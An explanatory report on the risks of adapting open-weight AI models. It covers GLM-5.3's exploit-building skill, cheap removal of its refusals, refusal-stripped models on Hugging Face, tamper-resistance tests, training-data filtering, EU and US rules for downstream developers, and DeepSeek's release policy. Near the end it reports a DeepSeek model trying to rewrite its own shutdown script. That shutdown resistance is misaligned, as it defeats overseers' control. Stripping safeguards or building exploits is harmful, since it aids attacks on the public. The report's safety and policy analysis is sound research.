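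Even a 12% success rate is a concern because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had a 12.2% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time. The 73% figure is probably too high for any particular bug, since the successes are likely to cluster on the easier ones.

These bugs were also already known, and most people's browsers install fixes automatically. A single session with GLM-5.3 produced a more worrying result. A researcher had the model examine a local copy of a popular browser for a day, and personally spent less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert, so a novice might not have got as far.

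Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it benefits when people think open models are dangerous. CAISI has no such stake, and its assessment, published 12 days earlier, ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

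Removing the refusals altogether cost Anthropic's researchers about $1,200, and the altered model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A model that complies can still fail at the task. As a rough calculation, if the least effective technique gets the model to cooperate 64% of the time, and it then writes a working browser exploit 12.2% of the time, the attacker succeeds in about 7.8% of attempts. Removing the refusals raises this to 12.2%. Spending the same $1,200 on GLM-5.2 would have produced no successes on the 100 open-source programs, because that model lacked the skill.

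Most of the danger in GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed therefore comes from Z.ai's training. Axios reports that the company let the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The training rewarded the model for exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai did not intend the resulting large improvement in building exploits.

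Newer closed models were already further ahead. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that, in Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were about equal at finding flaws (84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5). But Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 130. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's 12%, probably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits.

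There is little public evidence so far that criminals have used GLM-5.3 to do serious damage. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The point is fair, but a month is a short time, and the developer of a model running on a private server has no records that could connect it to an attack.

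Criminals may also have lacked the skill to use such models well. In June, when GLM-5.2 was new, a security expert quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use were not very good. The expert thought criminals were not yet as able to use AI on a large scale as they wanted to be. A model that can work for a day with less than an hour of supervision would reduce the skill they need.

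### Refusal-removed models on Hugging Face

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker's Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). 10a Labs found that many files of this kind are compressed copies of one another, so there are fewer distinct models than the total suggests. The total also leaves out altered models that their uploaders did not label. It doesn't measure how many of the models can do anything dangerous, since removing refusals from a small, weak model doesn't make it more capable.

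Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It does not clearly cover a model that only refuses less. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The uploader's other version with refusals removed stayed up, although people had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader says this version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

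Other uploaders still openly advertised models for attacks. The makers of one GLM-5.3 variant say they tested it by having it produce ransomware and programs that record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others. Because the policy judges a model by its advertised purpose, uploaders can also easily get around it by deleting a few words from the model's name without changing the weights. Hugging Face could instead consider what the original model can do, and restrict altered copies of the few models that are good at building attacks. This would require using outside tests such as CAISI's or running its own.

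Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals and calls them "censorship", told Transformer that the process simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article, reports him as saying that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He is in a good position to hear from users, but people who want a model for fraud are unlikely to tell him.

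Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that professionals can use unrestricted models to investigate weaknesses, but calls the collection on Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but offering the finished models to everyone is different. The $1,200 cost of altering GLM-5.3 supports both points, since it would not stop a criminal gang but would put off many people who are merely curious or angry. Some open models also need specialised hardware, which can be a bigger obstacle than their refusals.

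何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, goes further than Woodward and thinks the benefits of these models don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how refusals work inside a model, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions, so that people could customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

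Nothing of this kind is ready for wide use. For now, a system prompt that grants a specific permission, like the hospital pharmacy's, is safer to try first than an altered copy of the model that will usually try to answer everything.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Developers could also make refusals harder to remove. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to do this, and many report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observed that when other people test the models, even the most resistant withstand only several hundred steps.

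To test models and defences under the same conditions, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, subjected 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, and most of the others were forms of harmful fine-tuning. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials. A defence that survives one fixed attack may fail when the attacker just changes the learning rate, and a real attacker can make as many attempts as the computing budget allows.

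They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, some attacks produced models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of their ability, so their answers might have been useless to a criminal.

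At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harm score above 0.74 while preserving its ability. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Hossain and colleagues used the weights those researchers had published, so the failures can't be due to mistakes in reproducing the defences.

A vague answer earns less than a detailed one, so a score of 0.74 doesn't mean that a model answered 74% of the requests. Each score is also the model's worst result out of hundreds of trials. An attacker who tried one method with standard settings would often do less damage, and a defence that forces attackers to search for the right settings still makes them spend time and money. But once one person finds the settings and uploads the modified model, everyone else can download it.

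The experiments don't point to an obvious way of training more resistant models. For Llama 3 and Qwen3, the chat versions differed in resistance from the versions before chat training, but in opposite directions. All five defended models started from the same Llama model, so a defence might work better on another model. Developers can also limit what a model knows, but these tests measure whether it will answer.

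### Filtering dangerous knowledge before training

If a model never learns how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals won't let users get that knowledge from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tests this idea by filtering out material related to biological threats from a model's original training text. Casper and colleagues, whose review O'Brien co-wrote, report that the filtering significantly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology. It took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

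The filter also removed many harmless documents. A clinic might notice this, because articles about how viruses spread or how vaccines work can look a lot like the material the filter is meant to catch. The clinic's engineer should test a filtered model on ordinary questions about infections before choosing it.

Filtering training data doesn't always work. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training text, but Wallace's team found this filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how developers filter and how much they remove. Removing text about a whole field of science seems to give lasting protection, while removing text about a narrow topic does not. Developers often don't report in their model cards how much text they filtered, so outsiders can't easily work out why one attempt succeeded and another failed.

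A filter also can't catch everything in a collection of trillions of words in many languages. Models can piece together facts that no single document states, and it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. The developer may discover only at the end of training that the filter was too weak, and have to start again. Someone can also add the missing information to the finished model by training it further or connecting it to the web, as Wallace's team did in its biology tests.

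Removing toxic text or examples of compliance from the training data does little to make a model's good behaviour last. Casper and colleagues contrast knowledge, which models mostly acquire in their original training, with simpler tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering would therefore not have stopped the clinic's chatbot from losing its refusals when the clinic fine-tuned it on nurses' answers, and would only have limited what the chatbot could reveal afterwards.

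Hacking is harder to filter out than biology, because a programmer who fixes a security flaw needs much the same knowledge as a criminal who exploits it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the two. A model that had never read about security flaws would probably write less secure software, and it would be little use to the defenders who benefit from GLM-5.3.

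Developers have more control over what they deliberately teach. Z.ai chose to reward GLM-5.3 for success at security tasks. It could have tested the model's ability to build exploits throughout that training and changed the rewards when the skill grew faster than intended. This might not have kept GLM-5.3 harmless, since a model that gets better at general programming may also get better at building attacks.

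## Who answers for an adapted model: the European Union's one-third rule

Z.ai decided what to teach GLM-5.3, but it can't control what other people do with the weights. A law that covered only original developers would miss everyone who adapts a model afterwards, but one that covered every adaptation would apply to clinics, students and the volunteers who compress model files. The European Union has tried to pick out the few adaptations that matter by how much computation they take.

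### When an adapter becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

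Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't say who is responsible once somebody else has changed the model. The Commission tried to fill this gap in July 2025 with guidelines under which a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). The Commission expects a change to be that significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

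The FAQ treats the one-third threshold as almost the whole test, whereas Orrick stresses that it is only an "indicative criterion". Under the FAQ's wording, someone who uses little computation to remove a very capable model's refusals is not a provider, but on Orrick's reading the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

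Original developers often keep secret how much computation they used for training. If a downstream developer doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

Someone whose modification passes the one-third threshold takes on duties for that modification only. The new provider has to document what it changed and which data it added, but not how the original developer built the model. The duties are heavier if the original model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Orrick explains that the modified model then also counts as having systemic risk. Its new provider has to notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the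 weights from theft.

Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### A worked example

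A common approximation of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to change the weights.

Suppose the clinic chooses a model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

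6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

so the line is at 2.4 × 10²³. The clinic fine-tunes the model on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 15 million tokens. This takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

about 330,000 times less than the line. Training an adapter would take roughly a third less again, because the software doesn't have to work out changes to the frozen weights.

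The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the token counts differ. The clinic would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. With examples of the same length and three passes over the data, that would take 3.3 billion examples.

The same arithmetic gives rough figures for some of the adaptations that made models harmful.

| Change | Operations | Distance below the line |
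|---|---|---|
| The clinic's fine-tuning | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 330,000 times |
| Ten harmful examples, Llama 2 7B | about 10¹⁵ | about 27 million times |
| GPT-4chan | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10 times |
| System prompt or altered chat template | None | – |

The second row assumes examples of 500 tokens, five training passes, and an original model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The third assumes that posts on /pol/ averaged 100 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, and that GPT-J was trained on about 402 billion tokens. Even with 134.5 million posts, Kilcher would have stayed well below the one-third threshold. Both original models also took less than 10²³ operations to train, so the Commission would not normally treat them as general-purpose models.

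### What computation measures well, and what it misses

Computation is a convenient measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, from numbers they already have, and regulators can check the result without running the model. It also roughly tracks added capability, since teaching a model a lot of new material usually takes a lot of training. The one-third threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without heavy paperwork, as the Commission intended.

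Training compute is a poor measure of lost safety. Training on ten examples was enough to undo Llama 2's refusals, and the malicious prompt in the study by Yang and colleagues reversed a medical model's advice without any training. Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $1,200. If they had spent all of it on graphics processors at $2 an hour, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would have bought about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a fortieth of the lower fallback threshold. The threshold based on GLM-5.3's own training compute would be much higher.

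The rule can also apply to harmless work. A university that trained the 8-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens of text in European languages would become a provider, even if the result was safer than the original.

The one-third threshold also depends on how much computation was used to train the original model. Further training on 1 trillion tokens would be 7% of the original computation for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, but 40% for a model of the same size trained on 2.5 trillion. Two companies could therefore do the same further training but have different duties because they started from different models.

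The guidelines also don't specify whether a developer has to add up a series of smaller changes, according to Orrick, which advises companies to keep a running total in case they have to. The clinic could retrain its chatbot every week for centuries without getting near a third of the original computation. A company that repeatedly trains a model on large new collections of text might get there in a few years. The problem is harder on model hubs, where ten strangers could each build on the previous one's version, using 5% of the original computation each time. Together they would have used half the original computation, though none of them would have come close to a third alone.

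### Responsibility below the line

Almost every adaptation falls below the one-third threshold, and Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specifies who must make sure that these smaller changes comply. This seems to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even for a change it didn't make, unless the downstream developer markets the model under its own name.

That would be hard to apply to open weights. Meta would have to keep its documentation up to date for fine-tuned versions it doesn't know about, and the Act doesn't require the people who made them to tell Meta anything. If nobody updates the documentation, the next person to download a fine-tuned model may be relying on a description of the original, whose biases and risks could be quite different.

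Orrick suggests that providers solve this by contract. A licence could require customers to report their changes, allow audits and pay any resulting fines, and it could limit the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. This may work for a company with a few hundred paying customers, but an open-source developer risks losing its exemption if it restricts modification. The Commission counts a licence as open-source only if people may use, change and redistribute the model freely. The guidelines do accept reasonable terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore probably forbid people to turn its model into a hacking tool, but the ban would be harder to enforce against an anonymous uploader.

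### Laws that ignore computation

The AI Act also has rules for AI systems, the finished products built on models, which depend mainly on what the system is for. Under Article 25, an organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if, for example, it changes an ordinary system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the clinic could take on the duties of a high-risk provider without training anything if it wrote a system prompt telling its general chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first.

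Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The clinic should check the amended Act for the date that applies to its product. Parliament's ban on systems for making non-consensual intimate images also depends on a system's design and safeguards, so small size would not exempt an adapter trained on 20 photographs.

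Privacy law also applies. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes in a footnote that the EU's data protection regulation covers personal data used for fine-tuning. The clinic needs a lawful basis for training on patients' messages, however many it uses.

People hurt by an adapted model may be able to sue under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defect, even if they weren't negligent. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, the test includes whether the change created a new hazard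 or increased the risk. This is much closer to what went wrong in the fine-tuning experiments than a count of operations is.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. A research group like EleutherAI would probably be exempt for a model like GPT-J, while a company in Chai's position would not. The injured person still has to prove the defect and its link to the harm. A court can presume either one if it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. That could help a family like Pierre's, who could hardly be expected to work out which version of a chatbot had been running.

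Criminal law can apply to individuals who would never register as providers. Williams and colleagues mention a planned British offence covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Because such an offence depends on the model's purpose, it could apply to the maker of a small adapter as easily as to the maker of a large model.

American state laws on frontier AI mostly do not cover those who adapt existing models. California's SB 53 applies to developers who have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the total, but the clinic's 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations are about 140 million times too few. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers, so they are unlikely to reach ordinary fine-tuning. At the federal level, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called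 for a voluntary evaluation process for frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, by the order's own terms, its section on that process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

### Regulating the developer or the adapter

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare three ways to close the gap. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. It could make original developers guard against harmful modifications. Or it could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without passing new regulation.

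Direct regulation targets the people who modify a model, but there are many of them, from individuals to large corporations, and the burden would fall hardest on the smallest. They may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of their changes. The paper therefore suggests limiting any duties to a subset of downstream developers, ideally those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These developers are hard to identify, since a threshold based on computation would miss nearly everyone who removes a model's refusals. A threshold based on the original model's capability would at least single out people who alter models like GLM-5.3.

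Regulating original developers is simpler because there are few of them and they have money and expertise. But they can't foresee every modification, and strict rules might make them overly restrictive. The paper also warns that a regulator might be unable to step in directly when the original developer's measures fail. Such failures should be expected with open weights, since Hossain and colleagues found an attack that worked on each of the 21 models they tested. Duties on original developers would be more useful if they covered what developers teach a model and whether they release it.

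Guidance costs little and suits the clinic well, because a well-meaning team that learned how fine-tuning can weaken refusals would probably test for it. But guidance would not stop an uploader who advertises a model for writing ransomware.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor the downstream market and add narrow duties if those measures leave too much risk. This order makes sense for accidents, because a later rule can still reduce them. It is riskier for very capable open models, because a government that waits for evidence of harm will act after the weights have spread.

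### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of leading American companies. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the labs that make them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

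On 24 July, 32 companies and industry organisations published a letter against premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Hugging Face among the signatories. EconoTimes reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find weaknesses and rehearse attacks. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that open models let many independent teams look for faults. With open models, customers can keep their data in-house, choose a cheaper model for a simple task and avoid depending on one supplier.

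In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer at once, which supports the point about dependence. The point about defence is harder to judge. The lag between closed and open models gives a head start only to defenders who can use the best closed ones. A small hospital's security team was unlikely to be among Anthropic's selected partners for Mythos Preview, so it might have had nothing as good until GLM-5.3 came out, and criminals got that model on the same day.

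Many signatories would also gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Smaller companies have more to lose from a ban. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026).

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argues in the full text, reprinted by Davison (2026) in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, that barring American businesses from using these models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because those who commit such crimes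 are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. This is right about deliberate misuse, but it leaves out businesses that download a model with a hidden fault. A ban by country would be a crude remedy for that, since a repackager anywhere can alter a file.

Nvidia and Anthropic thus both oppose blanket bans, but they disagree about what to do instead. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and mandatory safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. The letter defends distillation as a common and mostly legitimate technique. Amodei also rejects the idea that wider access automatically favours defenders over attackers, according to 李 (2026), in *Anthropic 否认支持禁止开源权重 AI，呼吁加强安全测试*.

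Critics doubt that mandatory testing differs from a ban. The software developer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, accuses Anthropic of "advocating for what amounts to a ban". That would be true if a model's safeguards had to survive tampering, because no capable open model could pass such a test today. If the test measured only how dangerous a model is with its refusals removed, most open models would pass, though a few like GLM-5.3 might not. Anthropic would profit from the stricter test, which is a good reason to have somebody else set it.

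People who want controls on release can point out that it is the last moment when anyone can stop a model from spreading. If a developer delays a safe model for six months, it can correct the mistake by publishing the model, but it can't take back a dangerous model after publication. A six-month delay would also give software companies time to fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. Downstream rules can't undo a dangerous release, because a criminal with a private server won't file documentation with the Commission. The main weakness of this case is that one country's delay doesn't bind developers elsewhere, so software companies get less time if a foreign rival releases a similar model.

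### DeepSeek's release policy

China's position is less permissive than American critics sometimes assume. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 3 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy. The company says it remains committed to open weights but will approve releasing a model for download separately from offering it on its online service. Its staff compare each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model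 weights* (2026) and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against fixed "red lines", measures to reduce risk and approval by an ethics committee |
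| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus documented proof of a safety margin below the red lines |

Rating each area separately is sensible because a model can be mediocre overall and still be the best available at hacking. If DeepSeek had built a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skills in September 2026, the policy would probably have rated it L2, since no open model was better at hacking but Anthropic's Mythos 5 was. The policy would then have allowed its release under conditions, including that DeepSeek consider a staged roll-out like the one Z.ai chose.

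The tiers also depend on what competitors do. If another company recklessly released a very dangerous open model, DeepSeek could publish anything weaker under its standard procedure. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with earlier open models has the same weakness. The red lines are meant to be a fixed limit, but L1 models aren't checked against them.

Before any open release, DeepSeek will test the model without the filters that surround its online service. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, had recently found in tests that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. But removing the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. The published descriptions don't mention fine-tuning the model to cause harm, a step OpenAI took with gpt-oss, so the tests could still underestimate how harmful the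 versions people make from the weights will be.

Outsiders will have little information to check DeepSeek's release decisions. The company promises that each model card will describe the risks it assessed and its reasons for publishing, which would help a clinic choose a model, but it doesn't commit to publishing the full safety analysis for its most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, safety, legal and product, and may invite outside experts, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The policy separates the people who evaluate models from those who release them, but both groups work for a company that wants its models to be popular.

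The policy may no longer stand. The same Chinese news site noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and relied on copies that users had saved. DeepSeek may have taken the document down to correct it or because the company was reconsidering the policy. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, had recently announced that they would reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models.
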